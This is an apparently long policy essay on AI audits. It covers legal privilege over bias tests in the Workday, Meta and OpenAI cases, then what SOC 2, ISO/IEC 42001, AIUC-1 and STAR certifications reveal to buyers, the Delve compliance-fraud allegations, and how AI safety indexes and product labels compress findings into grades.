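The most important US ruling on AI tests so far favored the company. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and that every application failed. He and other applicants are suing Workday, claiming that its AI tools discriminate. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that the applicants had asked for internal data and audit documents by May 2025. Workday replied that even the underlying data was protected because its lawyers had to curate it. The applicants were still waiting for the material in January 2026, though the judge saw strong evidence that their own lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

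On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday could withhold the data, code and results of its bias tests. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she relied on Workday's statements that its lawyers had curated the data, that the purpose was legal advice rather than business, and that it had not submitted the data to a regulator. The applicants argued that privilege does not cover facts. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* reports that the judge agreed raw data is not privileged, but said a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyze it can reveal the lawyer's thinking.

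The applicants also argued that Workday had waived the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet" and by showing an external auditor some 2023 test data for another tool. The judge disagreed, because mentioning outside the lawsuit that the tests existed was not enough to waive the privilege, and Workday had not used the results to defend itself in court.

In practice, the distinction between facts and lawyers' choices has helped the applicants less than it might seem. They could run their own tests if they had the applications that went through Workday's tools, but those belong to the employers who use the software. Beeler found that Workday had no legal right to obtain them on demand. Maatman and colleagues note that some employers had meanwhile told the applicants to ask Workday. Strydom (2026) reports in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own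 Settings* that in July the court also rejected the argument that Workday possessed the data because it was on Workday's servers. The applicants did win access to reports on the makeup of Workday's own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire.

The district judge let the privilege ruling stand in June, but it does not bind other courts. It is also a poor precedent for independent audits. Workday won because lawyers chose what to test, and an independent auditor is supposed to make that choice itself. Giving a company's lawyers more control over an audit strengthens the company's claim to privilege but gives outsiders less reason to believe the result.

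Involving a lawyer is also not enough on its own to protect a document. Favro's *AI Governance* contrasts Workday's tests with a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs in the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI. The court treated the spreadsheet as a business document even though lawyers had apparently helped make it.

### When lawyers edit the findings

Privilege can also fail because of what the lawyers advised. In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms*, the District's attorney general accuses Meta of misleading consumers about its platforms' effects on teenagers. Four internal documents from 2022 and 2023, when a related lawsuit was already under way, describe lawyers' advice to Meta's researchers. In October 2025, the Superior Court of the District of Columbia found that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove," "block" or "limit" parts of their work on harm to teenagers in order to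 reduce Meta's liability.

The judge ordered Meta to hand over the documents under the crime-fraud exception, which denies privilege to advice that furthers a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. She found probable cause to believe this had happened, which is a lower standard than finding that it did. Meta asked the District's highest court to intervene. The court refused in July 2026 because the ruling was not a "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that had supported Meta.

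In January 2026, a federal judge in California reached the opposite conclusion about Meta's documents about its research on young users. *Meta didn't engage in evidence destruction in social media case* (Yuan, 2026) reports that Meta could keep its communications with lawyers confidential if it produced complete versions of the research documents. In June, a magistrate judge again refused to apply the exception but ordered Meta to hand over more versions of a disputed slide deck, according to *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (Daily Journal, 2026).

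The California approach seems better suited to audits. If a company's lawyers persuade an auditor to delete a finding, the people suing need the earlier draft much more than the lawyers' emails, so auditors should keep their drafts.

### Publishing only the good news

Suppose a company sells a tool that recommends job applicants to employers. Its lawyers hire an auditor to test whether the tool treats women and men equally in six kinds of job. The auditor finds no meaningful difference in four of them. In the other two, warehouse work and sales, the tool recommends 30% of the men and 21% of equally qualified women. The lawyers write a memo on the legal risk. The company then publishes a summary saying that an independent audit of four job categories found no bias. A woman whom the tool rejected for a warehouse job sues and requests all the documents from the audit, including the lawyers'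 memo.

Her lawyers would first argue that the audit was never privileged. The published summary suggests that the company wanted the audit for marketing, just as the wide distribution of Mandiant's report suggested that Capital One had wanted it for business purposes. Emails from the sales department asking when the audit would be ready would help her even more. If the judge agrees, she gets the full report, and the judge doesn't have to decide whether the company waived privilege.

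If the audit was privileged, the judge has to decide how much the summary revealed. Workday had revealed only that it tested for bias, whereas this company revealed results. But the judge in the Meta case reasoned that a company can disclose a general conclusion without waiving privilege, as long as it doesn't disclose a protected communication. She also rejected the argument that Meta had waived privilege when an executive publicly denied burying unwelcome research, because Meta had not made the statement to gain an advantage in a lawsuit. A company could use this reasoning to defend its summary.

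The risk grows if the company cites the summary in its defense. Courts do not let a party rely on part of its privileged material while withholding the rest. They may extend the waiver to everything on the same subject, but how far they will go is uncertain. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, writers suing the company had their lawyers test ChatGPT and cited the favorable results in their complaint. According to Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit*, they had to disclose the prompts and outputs behind those results, but their other tests stayed protected. If a judge ruled the same way here, the woman would get the results for the four jobs she had not applied for.

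| Document | After the company publishes the summary | If it also cites the summary in court |
|---|---|---|
| Results for the four good categories | At risk | The company will very probably have to produce them |
| Results for warehouse work and sales | Open to dispute | At serious risk, because the summary misleads without them |
| The lawyers' memo | Probably still protected | Probably protected, unless the company argues that it relied on legal advice |
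| The tool's ordinary records of applicants | Not privileged | Not privileged |

The exception for legal advice comes up in another part of the OpenAI copyright litigation. OpenAI had deleted two datasets of pirated books and said it did so because it was not using them. A magistrate judge ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had waived privilege over its lawyers' communications about the deletion, but the district judge reversed the ruling in February 2026. Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved* explains that stating a fact or denying a deliberate violation does not waive privilege, but relying on privileged advice to prove good faith can. The company with the hiring tool could therefore deny that it discriminated on purpose without waiving privilege. But if it claimed it believed the tool was lawful because its lawyers had reviewed the audit, it would probably have to produce the memo.

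A company can avoid most of this uncertainty by ordering an audit for publication, which it should assume a court will see in full, and a separate analysis for its lawyers, which it never advertises. Houston Harbaugh, a firm that defends employers, recommends a similar separation between tests for legal advice and tests for regulators. This is sensible for the company, but it may look harder for faults in the private analysis than in the public audit.

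### Laws that protect some tests

Congress gave lenders a narrower protection in 1996. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender can withhold the results of a "self-test" for discrimination from regulators and rejected applicants, even if no lawyer was involved. The test must be voluntary and produce information that the lender could not get from its existing loan files. If the results show that a violation more likely than not occurred, the lender must take appropriate corrective action.

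In a typical self-test, pairs of testers with similar finances but different ethnic backgrounds ask for a loan. By the same logic, a bank that runs invented applicants through an AI credit model may be protected, while one that reanalyzes last year's real applications is not. The bank also cannot hide that it ran the test or what method it used. It loses the privilege if it voluntarily makes any part of the results public or uses them as a defense, so a lender would have lost its protection because of the favorable summary in the example.

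Many states have a comparable privilege for environmental audits, starting with Oregon in 1993. These laws generally cover voluntary audits and exclude information that a company must report. A company usually loses the protection if it does not correct violations promptly. Some states also grant immunity, which reduces or removes penalties for violations that a company finds, reports and fixes. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposes the privilege but reduces its own penalties on similar terms.

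A third kind of law deals with reports that a company gives to the government. Most federal appeals courts hold that a company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to a regulator loses the privilege against everyone else, though banks have a statutory exception for what they show their supervisors. Under the original 2024 version of Colorado's AI Act, the attorney general could similarly demand a company's impact assessments, and handing them over did not waive privilege. Such a rule lets a regulator read a candid document without making it available to future plaintiffs. It does not make an unprivileged document privileged, so it would give most independent audits little protection.

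### Does protection make companies look for faults?

Supporters of privilege argue that companies will not look for faults if every test could become evidence against them. An employer that has never tested its hiring tool can say it knew of no discrimination, but if it tests the tool and is slow to act on the results, it gives the plaintiff evidence. If protection leads to more tests and repairs, future applicants benefit even though past ones lose some evidence.

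Privilege can leave people who have already been harmed unable to prove their case. Guo needed the Duff & Phelps report because it was the only place Clark Hill had recorded what happened. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm is often worse off, since neither the applicant nor the employer may be able to tell why. Privilege also doesn't make a company fix the problems it finds, unless the law makes fixing them a condition, as Regulation B does.

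Evidence from environmental audits gives little support to the argument for secrecy. In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed manufacturers to evaluate state audit privilege and immunity laws, and found little sign that these protections led manufacturers to audit more. Such surveys rely on companies' accounts of their own motives, and states that pass these laws may differ from the rest in other ways.

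*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) used records of facilities that had reported their own violations under an EPA policy that reduced penalties for doing so. Facilities were more likely to report if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if they had immunity for the violations they reported. The study measured reporting rather than auditing, and it cannot show how many violations companies found but did not report. But it suggests that lower penalties, combined with a real chance of getting caught, can lead companies to disclose violations.

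Lawmakers could therefore reduce penalties for an AI developer that promptly reports and repairs a fault, while keeping the audit report available to anyone the fault has harmed. Developers would still have to pay for the harm, so some would prefer not to audit their systems. The temptation to skip audits is probably stronger than it was for factory owners, because a factory that skips an audit may still be inspected, and few AI developers expect an inspection.

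## What do business customers get to see?

A company can sometimes withhold a test report from someone suing it, but it may lose a sale if it withholds one from a customer. Businesses that buy AI services often ask for proof of security and good management before they sign. They usually receive some mix of a certificate, a restricted-use report that they may read only under a nondisclosure agreement, a short public version of that report, and the seller's answers to a questionnaire.

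Many sellers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, offer these documents through a website called a trust portal. Anyone can see there which certificates the company holds, and customers can request the other documents. Most of the documents cover security and management, such as who can read customers' data and how the company approves changes to its software. A hospital that wants to know how often a model gives wrong drug doses will learn more from the developer's published tests, or from running its own.

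### Inside a SOC 2 report

In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accounting firm assesses a service provider's controls against criteria from the AICPA. The criteria cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and accurately). Only security is required. According to Sensiba's *Key Elements of a SOC 2 Report*, cloud companies most often add availability and confidentiality. That combination omits processing integrity, which is probably the category closest to whether an AI product works correctly.

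SOC 2 reports follow a standard structure, which A-LIGN's *A Guide to SOC 2 Reporting* describes. Most begin with the auditor's opinion, which is unqualified (clean), qualified (clean except for stated problems), adverse, or a disclaimer because the auditor could not get enough evidence. Buyers need to read the opinion because a seller with a qualified one can still truthfully advertise that it has a SOC 2 report. They should also check that the report contains an opinion. In *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, the audit firm Linford & Co describes reading a supplier's SOC 2 report with a client and finding that the supplier had written the whole document itself, with no auditor's opinion.

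That document did contain a management assertion, as every SOC 2 report does. In it, the seller's managers state that the description of their system is accurate and that the controls meet the criteria. This is only the company's claim, which the auditor must examine.

The company also writes the system description, which describes the services, software, staff and locations the report covers and lists the outside suppliers the company depends on. The company can "carve out" a supplier, which means the auditor does not examine that supplier's controls.

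In the most detailed part, the auditor lists each control, how they tested it and what they found. If a control did not work as described, that is called an exception, and the company can add a reply.

Finally, the report lists controls that the customer has to operate. For example, a seller may rely on each customer to close the accounts of staff who leave. If a hospital forgets to do this, a former nurse may still be able to log in, even though the auditor gave the seller a clean opinion.

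### Type 1, type 2 and SOC 3

In a type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. In a type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. A young company may have only a type 1 report because its controls are new. That is a reasonable start, but the report doesn't show whether staff kept following a well-designed control, such as a rule that two people must approve every change.

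A SOC 3 report covers the same subjects as a type 2 report, but leaves out the detailed tests and their results so that anyone may read it. Amazon and Google publish SOC 3 reports on their cloud services. A reader learns that the auditor was satisfied, but not how many exceptions the auditor found.

The current criteria include little that is specific to AI. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the AICPA proposed new ones in October 2026, with points on model monitoring, manipulated prompts, poisoned training data and telling people when AI produced an output. The comment period runs until January 15, 2027. If the AICPA approves the new criteria, they will apply to examinations that start on or after December 31, 2027, so customers will not see the results until 2028 unless a seller adopts the criteria early.

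### A clean opinion that misses the model

Suppose a hospital group wants to buy an assistant that writes up doctors' notes. The seller provides a type 2 report for January to June 2026 with a clean opinion. The system description covers the web application, its database and the staff who support them. The assistant runs on another company's language model, which the seller has carved out of the report. In September, the seller switched to a new version of that model.

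The opinion may be entirely correct, but it does not cover what should worry the hospital group most. The auditor did not examine whether the model's developer keeps the patient records it receives, and the seller was not yet using the new version in the period under review. The hospital group should ask for the developer's own SOC 2 report and the seller's tests of the new version. The seller may instead offer a "bridge letter", in which its managers state that nothing important has changed since June. No auditor checks such a letter, and the switch to the new version is an important change.

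The report also contains an exception. The seller promises that a second engineer approves every software change. The seller made 900 changes in the six months, and 2 of the 25 that the auditor sampled lacked approval. At that rate (8%), 72 of the 900 changes would be unapproved. But the sample is small, and if the auditor chose it at random, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 26%, or roughly 9 to 234 changes.

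For the same reason, a sample without exceptions is weaker evidence than it looks. If one change in ten lacked approval, a random sample of 25 changes would still contain no exceptions about 7% of the time (0.9^25).

A seller can still get a clean opinion despite an exception, because the auditor may decide that another control made up for it, such as automatic tests of every change. The hospital group should ask what the two changes were, since a change could be as minor as a spelling correction on a help page or as serious as turning off the record of who opens patients' files. It should also ask whether the seller has checked the other 875. Someone who had read only the SOC 3 version would not know about the exception.

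### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives the customer much less to read. It certifies a company's AI management system, meaning the policies and processes the company uses to set goals for its AI, assess the risks and assign responsibility. A certifier audits these in two stages. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains that the certificate is valid for three years and that the certifier returns every year for an audit that takes a third as long as the first.

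The certificate is usually a page or two with the company's name, the scope, the certifier and the dates. Customers rarely see the audit report behind it, so they cannot tell what the certifier criticized. A company with uncorrected minor faults can still receive a certificate if the certifier accepts its plan to fix them.

The statement of applicability is more informative, if the seller will share it. It lists which of the 38 controls in the standard's annex the company uses and explains why it left out the others. The seller of the note-writing assistant might exclude the control on recording where training data comes from, because it does not train the model. That would be a fair reason, and the hospital group would then know to ask the model's developer about the training data.

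A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 can have good processes and still have a bad product. Sensiba, which certifies companies under the standard, acknowledges in an announcement about another scheme that ISO/IEC 42001 does not measure whether an AI agent's safeguards work. The limit is real, although Sensiba has an interest in pointing it out because it also sells assessments that do test agents.

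ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for the certifiers. The final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) barred them from advising their certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out a client's internal audits, even under another name. They could point out opportunities for improvement but not recommend specific solutions. The draft required each audit team to know about the client's kind of AI, and required certifiers to have insurance or similar cover in proportion to their clients' revenue. It also tied the length of an audit to the number of people who work on the client's AI, which makes it harder for certifiers to compete by selling quick audits.

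The US accreditation body approved its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier in September 2024, ten months before the standard for certifiers appeared, though general impartiality rules already applied. Accredited certifiers are still scarce in some places. In September 2026, only four held ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation from the joint body for Australia and New Zealand, according to *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026).

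### Schemes made for AI

AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, does test AI agents. It has more than 50 controls for areas such as security, reliability and privacy. AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of scenarios based on real incidents and repeats the tests every quarter. An accredited auditor such as Schellman collects evidence and writes the report. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a certified company receives a certificate and the full audit report.

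In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the rules, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused harm. This is a fair point, but AIUC receives the fee immediately, while the losses may come years later and the policy may not cover them.

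AIUC also helps clients find and fix gaps before the audit, as the Cloud Security Alliance describes. This is useful to clients, but AIUC may then test fixes it helped design. The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers are meant to prevent this kind of conflict.

The seller decides which agent to certify, so a buyer has to check that the certificate covers the agent being sold. KPMG's certificate, for example, covers only one agent, which interviews the firm's own staff to record their expertise. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG told CFO Dive that the certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks". Zeltser advises buyers to ask which tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

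In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that they describe as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It is still a pilot. The full launch is expected in early 2027, according to Journal of Accountancy.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, takes a more public approach with its STAR Registry, where companies post information about their controls for anyone to search. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* sets out two levels for AI services. At Level 1, the company answers a questionnaire about its own controls. It can earn an extra badge by submitting the answers to Valid-AI-ted, an automated service. THE Journal's *Cloud Security Auditing Tool Uses AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025) describes how the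 original version, for cloud companies, uses language models to score the answers. A language model can detect vague or incomplete answers, but it cannot determine from the answers alone whether the company does what it claims.

Level 2 adds an outside audit, which can be a SOC 2 examination, an ISO/IEC 42001 certification or an audit under the older security standard ISO/IEC 27001. Two companies at Level 2 may therefore have been through quite different checks. Microsoft and Zendesk were the first to reach it, in November 2025. Anthropic, Sierra and Zendesk had already posted their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in the registry, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Since June 2026, companies in the registry have also been able to display an AIUC-1 mark there.

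In April 2026, the alliance's new foundation for AI safety announced an annex on catastrophic risk to deal with failures that the alliance's list of AI controls does not yet fully address, according to Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026).

| Evidence | Who checks it? | Does anyone test the AI itself? | What can the public usually read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, type 2 | An accounting firm | Only if a control in scope calls for it | Nothing |
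| SOC 3 | An accounting firm | Only if a control in scope calls for it | The opinion and a short description |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certifier | Not as a rule | The certificate |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC and an auditor | Yes, every quarter | The fact of certification |
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | Nobody, or software that scores the answers | No | The seller's answers |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | A certifier or accounting firm, plus the software | Depends on the type of audit | The registry entry |

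### What the nondisclosure agreement costs

Sellers have a good reason to restrict a SOC 2 report, because the section on tests would show an attacker where their defenses failed.

But a nondisclosure agreement usually forbids customers to discuss the report with each other. Suppose 30 hospital groups buy the note-writing assistant, and each asks about the two unapproved changes. The seller tells one group that both changes were trivial and tells another that it is still investigating them. Neither group can discover the contradiction. If a specialist at one group notices that the report does not cover the model, she cannot warn the other 29, and some of them may not employ anyone who would notice.

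The assistant processes patients' medical records, but patients have no contract with the seller and so no way to request the report. They have to rely on the hospital having read it carefully. Journalists and researchers can't request the report either.

Sellers could reduce these problems without helping attackers. They could publish the audit's scope, its dates, the names of suppliers excluded from the audit and the number of exceptions, and let customers who have signed the same agreement discuss the report with each other. A seller with a wide scope and few exceptions might gain from doing so.

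### The accusations against Delve

Customers comparing notes seems to have been essential in the best-known recent dispute over compliance reports. Delve, a startup valued at $300 million, sold software that was supposed to get companies through SOC 2 and similar audits in days. In March 2026, an anonymous group calling itself DeepDelver (2026) accused the company in *Delve* of faking evidence and writing auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then approved without proper checks. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the members were former customers who had compared their experiences and used a leaked internal spreadsheet. They alleged that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors, with only the company's name and logo changed.

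Inc. reports that Delve disputes the accusations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that Delve's chief executive called the source a hacker rather than a whistleblower, that the startup investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve, and that a class action followed. Neither Y Combinator's decision nor the lawsuit proves the accusations.

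Templates could explain much of the similarity between the reports, because auditors reuse standard wording and a mistake in a template would appear in every report made from it. But templates could not excuse the more serious allegation, that draft reports already contained the auditor's test procedures and conclusions. If that allegation is true, the conclusions did not depend on what the auditor found.

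A buyer with one of these reports would have had little chance of noticing anything wrong, because a single copy of a standard text looks normal. The similarity became suspicious only when people compared hundreds of reports, which nondisclosure agreements are likely to prevent.

Several AI companies that were Delve clients, including Lovable and 11x, announced that they were moving to its competitors. They may have unknowingly given their own customers unreliable reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications are flawed, legal liability may fall on the companies that relied on them. A buyer can reduce this risk somewhat by looking up the accounting firm's license and asking the firm directly whether it issued the report. The buyer would need the auditor's working papers to find out whether the firm ran the tests, but customers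 almost never receive them.

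## What is lost when an audit becomes a grade or a label?

The certificates and short reports that customers see leave out most of what an auditor found. Anyone can read a letter grade or a label in a second, but it leaves out nearly all of the findings. Whoever designs the grade or label has to decide what to count, how much weight to give each part and what score passes, and those decisions can change which company rates higher.

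### How to make a grade

A grader chooses indicators, the facts to look at, and scores each company on them. The grader then weights the scores, combines them into one number, and divides the range of possible numbers into classes, such as A to F or "approved" and "not approved".

Suppose a grader scores two invented developers from 0 to 100 in three domains.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
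| Safeguards against misuse | 90 | 60 |
| Security of model weights | 40 | 70 |
| Incident reporting | 60 | 65 |
| Average with equal weights | 63.3 | 65 |
| Average if misuse counts half | 70 | 63.75 |
| Lowest score | 40 | 60 |

With equal weights, B leads. If misuse counts for half and the other two domains for a quarter each, A leads. If the lowest score decides, B leads again, although neither developer has done anything different. Raising the weight on misuse from 33% to just over about 37% is enough to put A ahead.

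An average lets a good score make up for a bad one. That is reasonable when the domains don't affect each other, but weak security can undo A's protection against misuse. Thieves who copy the weights can train the safeguards away, so A's misuse score of 90 is less reassuring while its security score is 40. In that case, the lowest score is a better guide. An insurer covering theft of the weights should ignore the average and read only the second row.

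The choice of indicators can also change the weights without anyone noticing. Suppose the grader splits misuse into chemical misuse and hacking, and each developer scores the same on both. An equally weighted average of the four domains then gives developer A 70 and developer B 63.75. Giving misuse half the total weight would produce the same scores, but the grader can still truthfully say that every domain counts equally.

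Converting the scores into classes removes more information. If a developer needs 65 for approval and the weights are equal, B gets it and A misses by less than two points, a difference that could depend on one grader's judgment of one indicator. If the cutoff is 60, both get approval, and a customer can't see that A scored 40 for security.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI developers about twice a year in its AI Safety Index. The Summer 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute collected evidence until June 3, mostly from the companies' own publications, along with news reports and results on public benchmarks. It also sent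 the companies a survey of 35 questions on matters such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so one expert could base a governance grade mainly on whistleblowing and another on company structure. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

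| Company | Score | Overall grade | Best domain | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

If the lowest domain decided, Anthropic and OpenAI would share a D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six would fail.

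The letter grades exaggerate some differences and hide others. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Its score then fell to 2.28, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C. The institute added an expert and two indicators between the editions, so a change of 0.03 is not reliable evidence about OpenAI. The institute also still lists the new score as a C+ in one place in its text. xAI and Mistral both received an F, although xAI's score is closer to that of Alibaba Cloud, which received a D-, than to Mistral's.

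The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that they all thought a company was mediocre or that one gave it an A and another an F.

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing have little to do with how safely a company works. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could reject that policy and still run careful tests.

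The institute acknowledges it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also did not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. A finding like the unapproved copies of weights in the earlier invented audit therefore could not have affected a grade. The gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not affect the company's grade either, because Anthropic disclosed the gap in August, a month after the index gave the company the highest overall grade.

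### Two other indexes

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, whether or not the disclosures are reassuring. It used 100 indicators worth one point each. Twelve concern how a company acquired its training data and five concern risks, so data acquisition counts more than twice as much as risk. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources, using an AI agent to help with the search. Two scorers worked independently and agreed on 89.4% of the scores. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

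A company can sometimes earn a point without disclosing the figure it was asked for. For example, a developer that rents its computing power can earn the energy-use point by stating that it doesn't have the figure and naming the supplier that does.

Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but Stanford University (2025) notes that the criteria also changed. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. Still, some of the decline reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

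The nonprofit SaferAI rates only what companies promise in their published safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, applied 65 weighted criteria to 12 companies and gave scores from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic). A company that combined the best practice on each criterion would score 51%. The ratings credit a promise whether or not the company keeps it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for promising outside audits and then hire an auditor who lacks expertise or independence. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. However, they publish a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees can point to the exact sentence.

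The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for its own grades on safety frameworks, but left the grading to its experts. They gave Anthropic a B-, which sounds fairly good, while 34% would be a failing mark in most schools. Some of the difference comes from the standard, since SaferAI compares AI developers with industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Some may come from timing, because SaferAI rated a policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026. (SaferAI updated its ratings in July, according to the institute.)

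Five companies appear in all three indexes.

| Company | AI Safety Index | Transparency index | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| OpenAI | 2nd | 3rd | 2nd |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 3rd | 2nd | 4th |
| Meta | 4th | 4th | 3rd |
| xAI | 5th | 5th | 5th |

The three indexes agree on which companies rank highest and lowest, which is some reason to trust those rankings. But none of the indexes is based on an audit. The graders did not inspect any company's logs, security or unreleased models. They relied mostly on public documents, many of which were the same for all three indexes, plus what some companies chose to tell them. A company with good documents would score well in all three even if its practices were bad.

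### Labels on AI products

Labels for AI products usually cover one narrow point, and buyers can easily read more into them. Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system must carry the CE mark once the rules for such systems apply. For most of these systems, including hiring tools, the provider assesses its own product and adds the mark. An employer who buys a marked tool learns that the provider claims to have followed the law and could face a penalty if the claim is false, but not how often the tool rejects qualified people.

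China requires labels on AI-generated content. These labels identify where a picture or text came from but give no information about the model's safety. Fairly Trained, a nonprofit launched in 2024, certifies that developers had permission to use their training data, which is useful mainly to publishers worried about copyright. Common Sense Media, which reviews films and apps for parents, tests AI products and gives them risk ratings. In 2025 it rated the versions of Google's Gemini for children and teenagers "high risk". Parents probably learn more from that rating than from the other labels, because the raters used the product and had a particular user in mind.

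Buyers can also make their own scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, rates 39 models on how well their developers answer 21 questions about documentation. The highest score is 38 out of 42, the second is 32, and eight models share third place with 31. The order of those eight in the published top ten is arbitrary, but an official skimming the list could think the first one is better than the other seven.

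A missing label is hard to interpret when labels are voluntary. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of restaurants that could choose whether to display their hygiene grade, suggests that some of the best restaurants with an A did not display it because they did not need it, while weaker ones displayed theirs to stand out. A well-known AI developer might similarly skip a label that a startup needs.

### What restaurant grades did in Los Angeles

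The best-known evidence on grades comes from restaurants, where researchers can count the people who fall ill. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. From January 1998, county inspectors gave each restaurant they inspected a letter-grade card, and cities in the county began requiring restaurants to put it in the window. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, so the main change was that diners could see the result.

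In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie used inspection results from 1996 to 1998, tax records for 13,544 restaurants and hospital admissions throughout California. Cities adopted the grade-card requirement at different times, so Jin and Leslie could compare restaurants under different rules during the same months. They found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Revenue had not responded to hygiene scores before the cards, but with them an A brought in 5% more than a B. Scores might have risen because inspectors became more generous, so the most important finding was that the cards reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

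*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) repeated that study's analysis with more hospital data and records of illnesses that must be reported by law. The 20% effect did not hold up. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California in the years before the cards, and illness then fell sharply across the region. The same calculation showed the same "effect" in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading. Ho and colleagues also point out that a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, so a study of only a few years will often find an effect that isn't there.

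Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They still find a marked decline in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but the difference from the rest of Southern California is not statistically significant. The rest of Southern California is the fairer comparison because the same outbreak hit it. The cards may also have improved kitchens in nearby counties, for instance through restaurant chains, but the end of a regional outbreak would look the same in the data.

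The reanalysis does not prove that the cards failed, because better study designs, Ho and colleagues write, lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect. But the drop in illness was the best evidence that the higher inspection scores reflected cleaner kitchens. Without it, more lenient inspectors could again plausibly explain some of the increase in scores.

### Grade inflation and who pays

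A restaurant inspector who knows that one more point means an A has a reason to overlook a cracked tile, especially with the owner standing beside him. If most inspectors do this, nearly every restaurant gets an A and the grade no longer helps diners choose. Ho's *Fudging the nudge* found this kind of inflation in San Diego. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the problem in New York was inconsistency between inspectors, and that there is some evidence inspectors have become more lenient over time.

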